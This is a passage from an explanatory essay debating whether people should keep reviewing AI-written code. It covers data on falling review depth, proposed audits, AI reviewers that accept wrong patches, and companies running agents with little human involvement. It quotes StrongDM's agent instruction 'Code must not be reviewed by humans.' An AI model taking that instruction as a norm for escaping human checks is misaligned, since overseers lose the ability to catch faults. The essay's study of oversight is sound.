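Bodkin and colleagues support the proposal with data on public AI projects from 224 organizations, comparing early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. Among regular contributors, the median increase in submitted code was 183%. People other than the author still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use. But human comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their earlier level on those pull requests, and to 36% on those with signs of AI use. For 42 accounts that submitted work in bulk, the share of pull requests with a human review fell from about 50% to below 30%.

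Reviewers may have written more comments in total even though comments per line fell. If a contributor's code grew 2.83-fold and comments per line fell to 46% of the earlier rate, the contributor would still receive about 30% more comments. Reviewers may be putting in as much effort as before, but spreading it over far more code. Comments are also a weak measure of understanding, and Bodkin and colleagues treat them only as a sign of where auditors should look.

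Nobody has tried the audits yet. The best indirect support is a 1996 experiment that Bodkin and colleagues cite. In it, Mosier and colleagues found that people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. Teams might still cram for the meeting, and auditors who depend on a company for income might pass work they should fail. The short notice and an independent review board are meant to limit both problems. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that a version for ordinary software could follow, but qualified auditors are scarce.

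### Should people review AI code at all?

Newman and colleagues report that OpenAI and StrongDM, a security software company, have built systems in which agents develop software with little or no human involvement. StrongDM's instructions to its agents include "Code must not be reviewed by humans." By contrast, OWASP, a security foundation, and Debian, a volunteer-run operating system, require human review of every pull request, citing security and the need for someone to be responsible.

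The best argument for dropping human review is that much of it no longer checks anything. At the company He and colleagues studied, silent approvals and unreviewed changes became more common, yet the company didn't have to undo a larger share of its work. An approval that is only a formality delays the work and gives false assurance, and the time would be better spent on stronger automatic checks.

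This argument holds where people have specified precisely what the software must do and the team would notice a fault quickly and could undo it easily. It is strongest when a machine can check everything that matters, as with formal proofs. By this reasoning, even the mail fix might have been an acceptable mistake if the team had reversed it before it reached many users. But a leak of customers' data can't be reversed, and duplicated code may do no visible harm for years.

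The best argument for keeping people involved is that machines check work against written requirements, while misfits come from requirements nobody thought to write down. AI reviewers don't yet make up for this, since the strongest one in the Django test accepted 45% of the wrong patches. Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI checks can't replace human understanding until someone shows that the checks are adequate. The argument for human review holds where reviewers know the product and have the time and authority to refuse a change. Requiring human approval for every change doesn't create those conditions, and it may produce more silent approvals when reviewers have a heavy load.

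The two sides are closer than their rules suggest on whether approval means anything without understanding. Bodkin and colleagues, who want more human oversight, write that "approval of AI-written output without comprehension is meaningless". They also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". The two sides disagree about whether to restore reviewers' understanding or stop asking for their approval.

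Some projects are keeping review. By February 2026, the public projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied merged about 12% of agents' pull requests without review, compared with about 14% of people's.

A team can also review a change without reading every line. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 71% said their reviews had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as intent and design, and 14% disagreed. Someone who knows the mail program could leave the changed lines to tests and AI reviewers, then spend ten minutes reading mail with the fix installed.
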